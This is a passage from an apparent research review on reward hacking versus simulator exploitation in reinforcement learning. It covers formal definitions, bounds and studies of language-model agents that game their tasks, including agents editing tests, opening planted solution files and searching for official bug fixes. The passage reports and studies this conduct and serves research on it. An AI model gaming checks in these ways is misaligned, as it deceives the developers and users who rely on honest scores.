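The absorption view works well when designers care about what happens in the simulator. If the designers of hide-and-seek dislike hiders who push ramps through walls, they can give that behaviour a low score without having to predict what a real ramp would do. The penalty for leaving the play area worked this way. The designers still have to notice each trick, but once they do, they can accurately call it reward hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

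This does not cover every game. Suppose the example with s1 and s2 is a video game, and its developers want a policy that will still play well after they fix the jump from s2 to W. They judge each policy by its value in the fixed game, and no reward in the faulty version can reproduce that ranking. Whether the true reward can absorb the fault therefore depends on whether the designers judge a policy by its simulated runs or by what it would do in another environment.

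*Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a dynamics gap, in which the simulated physics is wrong, from an objective gap, in which the simulator counts something as a success that would not be one in reality. For example, a simulator might count a part as successfully inserted because the robot pushed it to the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. A better success test would fix that. The absorption view treats a dynamics gap as though it were an objective gap. This is harmless in the landing example, where the episode ends with the braking and engineers can measure what the braking does to a real aircraft. The view fails when the real value of an action depends on later choices that the simulator leaves out.

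Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments, yet have no single reward that works in all of them. They conclude that designers must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. Designers who train a robot in a faulty simulator and then use it in the real world are dealing with two environments, and a reward that suits one may be wrong for the other.

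## The view that simulator exploits need their own definition

If designers judge a policy by what it would do in another environment, a definition can include that environment explicitly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in May 2026 by Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty, Esmeralda Whitammer and colleagues, takes this approach and is the fullest statement of the view. Its co-author David Abel also led the work on tasks that no reward can express. The paper covers world models, which are simulators that a neural network learns from data, but its definition applies equally to handwritten physics code.

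### One reward, two transition functions

Bhamidipaty and colleagues call an MDP without its transition function a task. A task therefore includes the states, actions, starting states, reward and discount factor. Given a task and a set of policies, two transition functions T and T′ are exploitable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π) < J_T′(π′).

Otherwise they are unexploitable. This is the definition of hackable rewards with two transition functions in place of the two rewards.

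In the landing example, the reward is minus the stress in both environments. The gentle landing earns more reward under real physics, but the violent one earns more in the simulator because of the overflow. The two transition functions are therefore exploitable, and the designers don't have to invent a reward that penalises hard braking.

Exploitability is a property of two transition functions, and the definition does not specify which one is real. To call the violent landing a simulator exploit, the designers must also specify that the real aircraft is the reference and that the simulator wrongly favours this landing.

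### The reality gap

Robotics researchers knew about the problem long before anyone defined it this way. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved neural networks in simulation to control a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, and then copied the networks to the real robot. Some simulations had no random noise in the sensors and motors, some had as much as the researchers had measured on the robot, and some had twice that amount.

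In a simulation with no noise, one network learned to avoid obstacles by always turning exactly ninety degrees, which took it round and round the room. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route and hit things.

Too much noise in the simulator caused the opposite problem. One network steered towards a lamp using a light sensor on each side of the robot. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were only just lit, and the network needed random changes in their readings to move the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

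The researchers scored the networks out of 10 for the quality of their simulated behaviour and for how closely the real behaviour matched it. The jittering network scored 7 for quality and 2 for the match, while another from the same set scored 5 and 6. The quality ranking of these two networks was therefore probably reversed on the real robot, although nobody measured their real values.

Jakobi and colleagues concluded that the match between simulation and reality is a matter of degree. The match was best when the noise was realistic, with an average score of about 8 out of 10 on both tasks. The scores were subjective and each average covers only five networks, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

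### The simulation lemma

The mathematical starting point is the simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). The paper presents an algorithm that explores an unknown environment, builds a model of it, and must test whether the model is accurate enough to plan with. The lemma shows that if every reward and transition probability in the model is close enough to the true one, then every policy's value in the model is close to its true value.

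Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the best possible version of this guarantee. Suppose the rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1. For each action in each state, measure how much probability the simulator gives to the wrong next states, and let δ be the largest of these errors. Now run the same policy in both environments:

1. At each step, the two runs can stay together with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
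2. After t steps, they are still together with a probability of at least (1 − δ) to the power t.
3. Once they separate, assume the worst, namely that one run earns 1 at every later step and the other earns 0.

Adding this up over all steps, with later steps discounted, gives the largest possible error in a policy's value:

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1) × δ), where h = 1 / (1 − γ).

The effective horizon h is roughly the number of steps that matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, h is 10, which is also the highest value any policy can have. An error δ of 0.01 can then change a policy's value by at most 0.83.

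The usual form of the older bound is γ × δ × h². It gives a similar figure of 0.9 here, but becomes useless for large errors. With δ at 0.5, it allows an error of 45 in a value that can't exceed 10, while Lobel and Parr's bound gives 8.2. They explain that the older proof keeps adding new errors at every step, until more than 100% of the probability is wrong.

### Robust decision processes

Other researchers treat the transition function as uncertain and look for a policy that performs well despite the uncertainty. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy may be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which people often estimate inaccurately. A robust decision process replaces the single transition function with a set of possible ones. The best policy is then the one with the highest worst-case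 value across the set.

If this set contained both the overflow and the correct physics, the gentle landing would be chosen, because the violent one is terrible in the worst case. But somebody would have to include the correct physics, and Feldt did not know that his simulator lacked it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes robust decision-making as an active field since the mid-2000s, so the mathematical study of uncertainty about physics is much older than the word "exploitable".

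While these earlier approaches focus on the size of a simulator's errors, Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask whether the simulator ranks policies in the right order. A simulator that overrates every policy by the same large amount still ranks them correctly, but one with tiny errors can put two similar policies in the wrong order.

### Why the reward theorems do not carry over

The theorems about hackable rewards can't be applied to transition functions just by changing the symbols, because value is linear in the reward but not in the transition function.

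The walking robot shows the difference. If one reward gives 3 for a running step and another gives 5, a reward halfway between them gives every policy a value halfway between its values under those two. But if running never causes a fall in one simulator and causes one two-thirds of the time in another, always running has a value of 30 in the first and 4.3 in the second, an average of about 17. In a simulator halfway between them, running causes a fall a third of the time, and always running has a value of only 7.5.

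The proof for rewards also compares the contour lines of two rewards in a single space of visit counts. With two transition functions, the same policy has two sets of visit counts, so the two sets of lines can't be drawn in a common space.

Transition functions are also more constrained than rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove their theorem about finite sets of policies by gradually changing a reward into its negative, which ranks the policies in reverse. Somewhere on the way, two policies tie before any pair has changed order. The reward at that point is unhackable with respect to the original, but not equivalent to it. This method fails for transition functions because probabilities can't be negative, so there is no negative to move towards.

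One older argument still works if policies may change during a run, so that a robot can flip a coin at the start and follow one of two plans. In any environment, the value of this mixture is the average of the two plans' values. If π is better than π′ in reality but they tie in the simulator, mixing a little of some third plan into one of them can break the tie the wrong way without changing their real order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that, among all such policies, two transition functions are exploitable unless they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. "Equivalent" and "trivial" mean the same here as they do for rewards.

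### The main theorem

Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed a new proof for policies that keep the same action probabilities throughout. They prove in Theorem 1 that if a set of these policies contains an open set, any two value functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent will rank at least two of its policies in opposite order. They call this a value inversion. Every imperfect simulator is therefore exploitable on such a set unless it is trivial or preserves the entire ranking.

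The proof looks at what happens when a policy changes slightly. At any policy, each value function has a gradient, which is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises the value fastest. There are three possibilities:

- The gradients point in different directions, though not opposite ones. Some small change then raises one value and lowers the other.
- They point in opposite directions. Following either gradient raises one value and lowers the other.
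- They point in the same direction.

In either of the first two cases, a small step one way and a small step the other way give a reversed pair.

The remaining possibility is that the gradients point in the same direction throughout the open set. Each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the gradients point in the same direction throughout a small region, they do so everywhere. Policies with the same value in one environment therefore also have the same value in the other. This makes one value an increasing function of the other, so the two environments rank all policies identically.

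A reversal can easily arise. Suppose the robot that can walk, jog or run falls one time in three when it runs in reality but only one time in four in the simulator, and the simulator is otherwise correct.

| Policy | Value in reality | Value in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Always walk | 10 | 10 |
| Always jog | 10.53 | 10.53 |
| Always run | 7.5 | 9.23 |
| Jog five times in six, otherwise run | 9.63 | 10.20 |

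The simulator ranks walking, jogging and running correctly, but it rates the mixture above always walking, when in reality the mixture is worse. The theorem guarantees that some misranked pair like this exists, but not how large the error is or how likely training is to find it.

Like the theorem about rewards, this one still holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all policies that rarely act at random.

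### Two counterexamples

Exploitation always implies hacking in a limited sense, because of the constructed reward discussed earlier, but hacking doesn't imply exploitation. Suppose a robot can press a green or a red button in any state. The proxy gives 1 for each green press and 0 for each red press, and the true reward does the opposite. The two rewards rank "always green" and "always red" in opposite order, so they are hackable. No change in the physics could produce this reversal, because the proxy gives the same reward for each press whatever state the robot reaches next.

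Some wrong rewards therefore have no equivalent among simulator faults, which is a good reason to keep the two ideas separate.

The other counterexample concerns finite sets of policies. Under some mild conditions, every such set has a pair of rewards that are unhackable without being trivial or equivalent, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the same conditions do not guarantee such a pair of transition functions. In their example, a robot starts in one of two states with equal chance. Each state has a right action, which pays 1, and a wrong one, which pays nothing. The set contains three policies:

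- one takes the right action in both states, so it earns 1 at every step;
- one takes the wrong action in both states, so it earns nothing;
- one takes the right action in only one state, so its value is somewhere in between.

This order is the same under every transition function. All transition functions are therefore equivalent on this set, so there are no unexploitable pairs that aren't equivalent.

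The example is completely safe, because no fault could make the simulator rank these three policies incorrectly, yet the paper presents it as bad news. The counterexample shows only that a certain kind of harmless disagreement isn't always possible, not that exploitation is hard to avoid on finite sets.

Such a pair does exist in other tasks. If running causes a fall two times in nine in the simulator, always running is worth exactly 10 there, the same as always walking. That tie doesn't exist in reality, but the simulator doesn't reverse the order of any two of the three policies (walking, jogging and running). Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which conditions guarantee a pair like this.

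### A tolerance and a safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter. In Grand-Clément's first example of a decision process, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives none, and both lead back to the start. If p is 0.51 in reality and 0.49 in the simulator, the simulator reverses the ranking of the two actions. But with a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the wrong action lowers the total discounted reward by only 0.09, from about 2.4.

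Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, ε. Two transition functions are ε-exploitable if some policy's value is more than ε higher than another's under one function and more than ε lower under the other. Setting ε to zero gives the original definition.

They then use the bound from the simulation lemma. For a reversal larger than ε in both environments, the simulator's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. If B is no larger than ε, this can't happen. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives the longest horizon at which the guarantee holds:

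H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a tolerance of 1 and a model error δ of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so the safe horizon is ½ × (2 + 20) = 11. This corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.909. For a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest error δ | Safe horizon with a tolerance of 1 | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
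| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Designers need a simulator about a hundred times as accurate to plan about ten times as far ahead. This is consistent with the common view that errors build up over a long plan.

Designers can lose far more than the tolerance ε without the definition counting it as exploitation. The definition requires both differences to exceed ε, so it excludes a case in which the simulator scores a disastrous policy only slightly higher. In the landing simulator, a stress of 85,535 would overflow and register as 19,999, so that landing would score one point better than the gentle one, which has a stress of 20,000. With a tolerance of 1, these two landings don't count as exploitation, although the violent one is 65,535 points worse in reality. A search that picks the highest score would still choose the violent landing.

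Lobel and Parr show that, given the bound B, the best policy in a simulator can be worse in reality than the best real policy by at most 2B, because the simulator may overrate the first by up to B and underrate the second by up to B. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) similarly shows that a model ranks two policies correctly if their real values differ by more than twice the largest error. With an error of 0.01 and a horizon of 11, a designer who chose a tolerance of 1 could therefore lose up to 2.

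### What one glitch does to the guarantee

The safe horizon offers little comfort about bugs, because δ is the largest error over all actions in all states. Suppose a simulator has a million such combinations and gets all but one exactly right. In the last one, a glitch always sends the agent to the wrong state. The simulator gives all of the probability there to the wrong next state, so δ is 1. The formula becomes

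H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε)] = ½ × [(1 + ε) + (1 + ε)] = 1 + ε.

With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 2. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10, so the designers would have to tolerate reversals of up to 9, even though no policy can be worth more than 10. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a δ of 1 as a maximally inaccurate model, but by this measure a simulator with a single deterministic bug is as inaccurate as one whose physics is wrong everywhere.

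The bug with s1 and s2 from the previous section is of this kind, since the simulator always sends one action to the wrong place. Rewards there run from 0 to 2, which doubles the bound on reversals to 18, but the largest actual reversal is 0.45. The bound is also much larger than the actual reversals in the paper's own comparisons. In one, the bound is 5.58 even though the two transition functions rank all the policies the same way.

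Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that some pairs of environments reach the bound, so it can't be improved using δ alone. In their example, one action keeps a robot in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, another may send it to a dead end, and the simulator swaps the two actions. A better bound has to use more information, such as how often a policy encounters the error. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single glitch can change a policy's value by at most 9 times the policy's simulated visit count for the faulty action, so a visit count of 0.001 limits the change to 0.009.

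However, this reassurance applies only to policies that rarely visit the glitch. If the glitch yields high reward, training will make the policy visit it more often, just as evolution did with the overflow. The largest error is therefore a reasonable measure for a search that looks for high scores, though a crude one for testing an ordinary policy.

### Ranking a handful of policies

Using a world model to choose between finished policies is an easier problem, because the set of policies is finite and often small. Several recent robotics experiments have tested whether the policies rank in the same order in the real world as they do in the world model.

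*PrimeSim* (2026) compares two world models with a standard robot simulator on eight policies. One world model ranked all eight in the same order as the simulator. The three best policies had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% in the simulator, but the other world model underestimated these rates by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Its estimates were therefore 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which put the best policy last of the three. Across all eight policies, its estimates still had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator's results.

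Reversals also occur when the reference is the real world. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models that generated video with two sampling steps ranked the robot policy Octo above another, OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. In *WorldGym* (2025), by contrast, a world model greatly overestimated the success of policies whose actions were unlike its training data, but still ranked them correctly.

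*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026), published in November, explains both results. Call the simulated value of a policy minus its real value the simulator's error on that policy. Then

simulated difference = real difference + (error on π − error on π′).

Two large errors cancel if they are equal. In the landing example, the simulator is exactly right about the gentle landing but overrates the violent one by more than the real difference between them, so the order reverses. The paper examines how much real testing it takes to discover a bad ranking, and treats the size of the errors as the wrong question. Its proposed method uses the world model to decide which policies to compare first, but rejects a policy only based on real results.

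Other researchers prefer a graded measure to a yes-or-no definition. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between simulated and real success rates as its main measure of a world model. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also reports a score called MMRV, which penalises a world model for ranking policies in a different order from their real performance. That paper appeared in March, so roboticists were already measuring order before Bhamidipaty and colleagues proposed what they believe is the first order-based notion of safety for world models. Their formal definition and theorems are new.

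A graded measure is more useful for comparing world models, because nearly all of them are exploitable in the strict sense. But an average can hide the reversal that matters most, as the correlation of 0.91 did in *PrimeSim*. These tests also rank fixed policies, whereas a policy trained inside a world model may have learned to exploit the model's errors. A good ranking is therefore weak evidence that training in the model is safe.

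### What the definition requires

The definition needs a reference environment, and for most tasks nobody has a complete one. This matters less for classifying a known case than for checking a simulator in advance, because engineers only need to know how two landings compare on a real aircraft to classify the landing, but they would have to compare every pair of policies to show that a simulator is unexploitable.

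For a game, the definition has the same problem as the broad view, because it can be hard to tell what the designers meant. In clear cases, such as the ramps that went through walls in hide-and-seek, the designers could still rank two policies without writing a perfect physics engine.

Both environments must also have the same states. A circuit simulator with no variable for radio waves would leave out the part of the laboratory that the evolved radio depended on. Designers can add the missing variable, but only after they know it matters. The theorems also assume that every state is reachable and that the number of states is finite. The first assumption fails in the simulator without falls, where the walking robot can never reach the floor. Real bodies violate the second because they move through a continuous range of positions. The definition still makes sense in such cases, but the proofs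 do not cover them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues list continuous states as future work.

Some environment faults lie outside the transition function. For example, a simulator with correct physics and a correct reward might always start the aircraft at too low a speed. Training in it could favour a braking program that fails in faster landings. The definition of model exploitation does not cover this case because it holds the starting states fixed as part of the task.

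The most obvious objection is that the definition covers too much. It counts a simulator as exploitable if falls are slightly too rare, and also if an overflow wrecks aircraft in a landing simulator. If almost every simulator is exploitable, calling one exploitable gives little information about it. The definition of hackable rewards has the same problem, and both are this broad because they consider every possible policy. The problem largely disappears if we consider only two policies, the one that training produced and the one that the designers would have accepted. The landing simulator is then still exploitable, but the simulator with slightly too few falls may well not be.

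### Comparing values directly

Hackable rewards and exploitable transition functions are both value inversions. One can therefore compare the training problem directly with the intended one, letting both the reward and the transition function differ. This comparison formalizes the broad view suggested earlier, and Theorem 1 already covers it because the theorem applies to any two value functions.

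The direct comparison matters most when there are two faults at once. Suppose the walking robot can only walk or run.

| Fault in the training problem | Reward for a running step | Chance that running topples the robot | Value of always walking | Value of always running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 in 3 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Reward slightly too high | 3.5 | 1 in 3 | 10 | 8.75 |
| Falls slightly too rare | 3 | 1 in 4 | 10 | 9.23 |
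| Reward slightly too high and falls slightly too rare | 3.5 | 1 in 4 | 10 | 10.77 |
| Reward far too low and no falls | 0.75 | none | 10 | 7.5 |

In the fourth case, the two small faults together make running look better than walking, though neither misleads the designers on its own. The separate definitions don't clearly classify this combination, because the two rewards are unhackable in reality but hackable in the simulator, and the two transition functions are unexploitable under the true reward but exploitable under the proxy. In the fifth case, two large faults cancel, so training favours walking, as the designers want. Yet the rewards are hackable in that simulator, and the transition functions are exploitable under the true reward. Comparing the training problem directly with the intended one shows a reversal in the fourth case but not in the fifth.

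The simulation lemma has always allowed for errors in both transitions and rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, Lobel and Parr's bound on the error in value is 0.83 for a transition error of 0.01 alone, 1 for a reward error of 0.1 alone, and 1.74 for both together.

A direct comparison can also be made when the states don't fully match. Jakobi and colleagues ran the same networks on a real robot and in a simulation that left out most of the real world, including the height of objects. Anyone who could score both sets of runs could look for reversals. The definition would still apply to this comparison, although the theorem would not.

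The general form no longer shows where the fault is, and finding it was the main reason for holding the environment fixed. With the two small faults, correcting either number makes walking better again, so the reversal gives no reason to blame one more than the other.

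## Whether reward and environment can be told apart

Holding either the reward or the environment fixed while varying the other requires knowing which part of a task is which. Only the broad view does not require this knowledge. In the landing example, the distinction depends on where a programmer happened to put one line of code.

### Two ways to code the overflow

In the version used so far, the number rolls over in the physics code, so the state records the wrong stress. Another programmer might store the full stress in the physics code but have the scoring code copy it into a variable that is too small, so the number rolls over in the scoring code instead.

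| | Overflow in the physics code | Overflow in the scoring code |
|---|---|---|
| Stress stored after a violent landing | 0 | 65,536 |
| Reward in training | 0 | 0 |
| True reward in the simulator | 0 | −65,536 |
| Proxy reward and true reward | Unhackable | Hackable |
| Simulated physics and real physics | Exploitable | Identical |

A gentle landing earns −20,000 in both versions. The run ends with the landing, so the agent never acts on the stored stress. It therefore receives the same rewards for the same actions in both versions, learns the same violent braking and would wreck the aircraft either way. Yet only the second version meets the definition of hackable rewards, and only the first meets the definition of exploitable transition functions.

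The two programs still differ, because a fault in the state affects everything that reads the state, not just the score. In the first program, an engineer who printed the stored stress would see a wrong number, and a safety monitor that flags any stored stress above 50,000 would miss the violent landing. In the second, only the scoring code is faulty, so the engineer would see the correct number and the monitor would catch the landing.

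Some programs don't store the stress, so it can't be printed. Suppose a single function takes the braking command and returns a score, doing the physics and the scoring together, as the energy model did in Punch's search for carbon structures. Because there is no state between the command and the score, a wrong score can only count as a fault in the reward.

### What belongs in the state

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* seems to show that a fault in the reward can't always be redescribed as a fault in the environment. In its counterexample with the green and red buttons, the two rewards are hackable, but no change in the physics could produce the same reversal. However, the proof assumes a fixed set of states. Suppose the designers add a display to the state and reward the robot with whatever number it shows. In the intended world, pressing red sets the display to 1 and pressing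 green sets it to 0. In training, crossed wires swap the two numbers. The reward function is now the same in both worlds, and only the transition function is wrong.

The same trick works for any reward. Let the state include a number m, let each step set m to R(s, a), and let the new reward be the current value of m. Every payment then arrives one step later, so

new value of a policy = γ × old value,

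and the policies keep their order (as long as γ is not zero). A mistake in R has become a mistake in the rule that updates m. This may look artificial, but an Atari game really does keep its score in memory alongside the positions of the player and the enemies, and the game's code updates all of them.

Conversely, a fault in the physics cannot always be moved into the reward. This works for the landing because nothing happens after the braking. But in the earlier example with s1 and s2, the simulator skips a choice that the real robot would have to make, and no reward can supply that choice. The distinction between reward and environment is therefore more than notation, but it is definite only after someone has decided what the state contains.

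### An imaginary Oracle and a phantom table

Dharna and colleagues describe two game-playing agents whose exploits are hard to classify as exploiting the reward or the environment. The first played NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Klissarov and colleagues had trained it with a reward built from a language model's judgments of what looks like progress. In one test, it had to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Earlier methods often failed, but this agent succeeded 40% of the time.

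The agent stayed on the first level and hunted for a yellow mold instead of looking for the Oracle. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, and a hallucinating player in NetHack sees every monster as a different, randomly chosen one at each step. A monster beside the agent often came to look like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it.

The fault could lie in the reward, because the designers wanted the agent to reach the Oracle but the check looked only for the Oracle's symbol. It could also lie in the screen, which showed something false. An MDP's six components don't include a separate one for what the agent sees, but researchers who add one usually count it as part of the environment. The transition function does not seem to be at fault, since hallucination is a deliberate feature of the game.

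The reward is a better candidate for the fault than the environment. The game behaved as its programmers intended, so the agent had no simulator fault to exploit. A true reward that required reaching the real Oracle would also rank an agent that explores honestly and occasionally gets there above one that eats mold on the first level, but the check ranks them the other way. The two rewards are therefore hackable, provided that the state records whether the player is hallucinating.

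The second agent made Minecraft items appear without crafting them. OpenAI's researchers trained it to imitate people in online videos and then rewarded it for obtaining items. It learned to collect the reward for a crafting table that it could not use, so it never got as far as making a wooden pickaxe.

Here a reader could blame the game, because its inventory displayed an item the player did not have, or equally the reward, because it accepted the displayed item even though the game had registered no crafting. The formal definitions don't settle which was at fault, because both apply. The rewards are hackable in the game with the glitch, and the games with and without the glitch are exploitable under the reward OpenAI used.

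The choice of reference environment could settle whether only the reward is wrong or the environment is too. If the reference is Minecraft as sold, the glitch is part of the game and only the reward is wrong. If the reference is the game the programmers meant to make, both the reward and the environment are wrong.

Dharna and colleagues point out that even under the faulty reward, an agent scores much less over a whole run with phantom items than with real tools, because it can't use phantom items to make anything else. The trick outscores only clumsy play, which is how an agent plays early in training. A version of the agent that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably make basic tools, did not learn the trick.

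### When the tests are in the environment

A language-model agent acts by writing text and commands. Its state includes the conversation so far and the files on its computer, and its transition function is whatever the computer does with the commands. The score often comes from programs and files on the same machine. If an agent edits a test, it changes the state, and a reward defined as "run the tests in this folder" returns a different result even though the rule is the same.

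*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* measured how often reasoning models exploit their tasks in eight settings, three of which involved code. An action counted as gaming if it scored highly and developers or users did not intend it. All the frontier models tested, most of them from 2025, gamed their tasks in a majority of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often.

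The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Increasing reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more often at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

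The settings contain different kinds of fault:

- In two coding settings, one unit test expects a wrong answer. The fault is in the reward, because correct code scores lower than code that satisfies the bad test.
- In the data-entry setting, the file describing one task is empty, and the check looks only for an answer in the right format. An agent can score by inventing an answer. The empty file belongs to the starting state and the loose check to the reward.
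- In the sales setting, agents can reach a quota by recording invalid sales with a tool that adds up the total. The tool is part of the environment, since the agent operates it, but it is also part of the reward, since its total decides whether the agent has met the quota.

Averaging over all eight settings therefore mixes these faults, which is reasonable for measuring a general tendency but not for learning which kind of fault agents exploit most.

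### Planted loopholes

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted the loopholes themselves so that they would not have to judge each run. In 21 text games, they gave the player access to a small set of files as well as the game, and software recorded whenever the player used a planted loophole. Each of 12 models played five runs of three consecutive games in every environment, and a run counted as a hack if the model used a loophole at least once.

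| Planted loophole | Number of games | Average share of runs with a hack | Where the fault is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | 13 | 12.7% | Starting state |
| A bug in the game's code | 5 | 34.8% | Varies by game |
| A file containing the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | Starting state |
| A file whose contents the opponent will read | 8 | 3.8% | Transition function |

In theory, reward and environment are clearly separate. Roth and colleagues define each game by its observations, actions, transition function and reward. Their additions extend the actions and transitions but keep the original game's reward, so every planted loophole should be a fault in the environment.

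The five bugs don't all fit this description. Three of them let the player make moves that the rules forbid, which is a fault in the transition function. The Minesweeper bug reveals hidden information, so it concerns what the player sees. In Sudoku, the board accepts an invalid entry and the win check then ignores it. That check determines the reward, so at least part of the fault is in the reward, although the formal description leaves the reward unchanged.

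The solution files are a stranger case, because nothing malfunctions. The computer opens the file correctly, and the game accepts the right answer. The designers placed the answer where models could find it, and the instructions for the main comparison didn't forbid looking. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity, but their software counts any reading of the solution as a hack. The 12.7% therefore reliably measures how often models opened the file, but less reliably how often they meant to cheat.

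A model's behaviour with one loophole also poorly predicted its behaviour with another. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened solution files in 7.2% of runs, exploited bugs in 8% and read the opponent's instructions in 34.3%. This is some evidence that the kind of loophole matters, but only five games contained bugs, so the particular bugs may matter just as much.

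### Looking up the answer

Coding benchmarks have produced similar loopholes by accident. Their builders often restore a real software project to a date before someone fixed a known bug, then ask an agent to fix the bug. Hidden tests decide whether the fix works. If the restored copy still contains the project's later history, it also contains the official fix.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether agents look for the answer even when it isn't there. Gui chose 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including Linux, and ran nine models three times on each. The agents had no network access, and Gui had removed all later history from their copies of the projects. Gui sorted the attempts into three levels of severity: looking for later versions of the project, searching the version-control system's internal storage for deleted material, and searching the rest of the computer.

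Nearly every model made such attempts, and more models tended to make them on harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which met the criteria on only one task, and Gui considered its search there ordinary engineering. One model reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a project in this way and that the fix might still be present.

Gui's results describe a tendency of the models, not a fault in the reward or the environment. In this experiment, the answer was absent, so searching for it could not raise the score. None of the definitions covers a failed attempt like this, because no policy gained anything and no ranking changed.

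Gui attributes the tendency to training in environments that did leak the answer. If that is right, the fault was still in an environment, but an earlier one. This is plausible, but the evidence for the cause is indirect because Gui examined records of the finished models at work and did not observe their training.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, counted successful attempts as well. They ran three open models on two benchmarks, with and without network access. They too removed later history from the local copies. In half the conditions, they told the models to work out the solution independently. The same three models judged every run by majority vote. In a sample, their verdicts agreed with human judges on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successes. The table gives the range across the three models on the larger benchmark, which has 300 tasks.

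| Condition | Runs with an attempt | Runs in which an attempt succeeded | Runs that solved the task after a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions, network on | 60.7–90.1% | 43.8–79.2% | 35.7–72.1% |
| Usual instructions, network off | 58.7–91.0% | 23.9–34.0% | 15.2–26.3% |
| Independence required, network on | 9.8–14.2% | 4.2–8.9% | 2.9–5.7% |
| Independence required, network off | 9.4–13.7% | 4.3–8.7% | 2.9–6.6% |

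Turning off the network changed the environment and made attempts less successful, but hardly affected how often the models tried. The added instruction made attempts much rarer without changing the tests or the files. The usual instructions neither allowed nor forbade looking up a solution, so part of what the judges counted as exploitation may have been a reasonable reading of an incomplete request.

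Attempt rates are also a poor proxy for success rates. On the other benchmark, with the usual instructions and the network on, one model made an attempt in 89.1% of its runs but succeeded in only 17.4%.

When an agent copies the official fix, it is not obvious what has gone wrong. The tests pass because the code works, and the internet behaves as usual. This outcome satisfies someone who only wants the bug fixed, but not someone who wants to measure the agent's skill. The second person could describe the fault in two ways. The true reward could give credit only for an independent solution, in which case the state must record how the agent arrived at its code. Or the intended environment could have no network, in which case the open connection is the fault.

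With the network off, the models must have found the information elsewhere, presumably much of it in their memory of code seen in training. Ludwig and colleagues count writing code from a remembered official fix as an exploit, and note that no change to the environment can prevent it. Gui counts the same thing as honest work, because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. Memory is part of the agent, so it falls under neither reward nor environment.

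### What the term should cover

These studies also define "reward hacking" differently. Roth and colleagues use it for agents that satisfy a task's formal requirements but violate its intended objective, whether or not anyone trains on the result. Gui defines it as a policy scoring high on the reward it is trained on without completing the intended task, but then applies the term to attempts that earn no reward.

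*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a 2026 post, argues that people use the term for two different things. One is "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces behaviour that developers wish the reward had not favoured. The other is "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task described to it in words. The two often occur together, but a model can learn flattery from a flawed reward without cheating on any stated task. A model can also learn to cheat without a flawed reward, for example by training on documents about reward hacking. The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for misspecified-reward exploitation.

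According to the post, misspecified-reward exploitation is a property of a model, the reward it trained on, and a true reward. This leaves out the environment, but a model's return depends on the environment it acts in, so the other three don't determine a score. The omission is harmless if everyone has the same environment in mind, but when a simulator has a bug, they don't.

In the landing example, the developers would not have wanted violent braking to earn a high reward, so the post's verbal description of reward hacking covers the overflow wherever it occurs. But when the overflow is in the physics code, the training reward and the true reward are the same function of the state, so comparing R with R′ reveals no problem.

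The proposal is clearly useful for language models because it stops people from treating a cheating model as proof that the training reward was flawed. The increase of 32% to 170% after reinforcement learning does suggest that training matters, but the researchers who measured it could not tell how much came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

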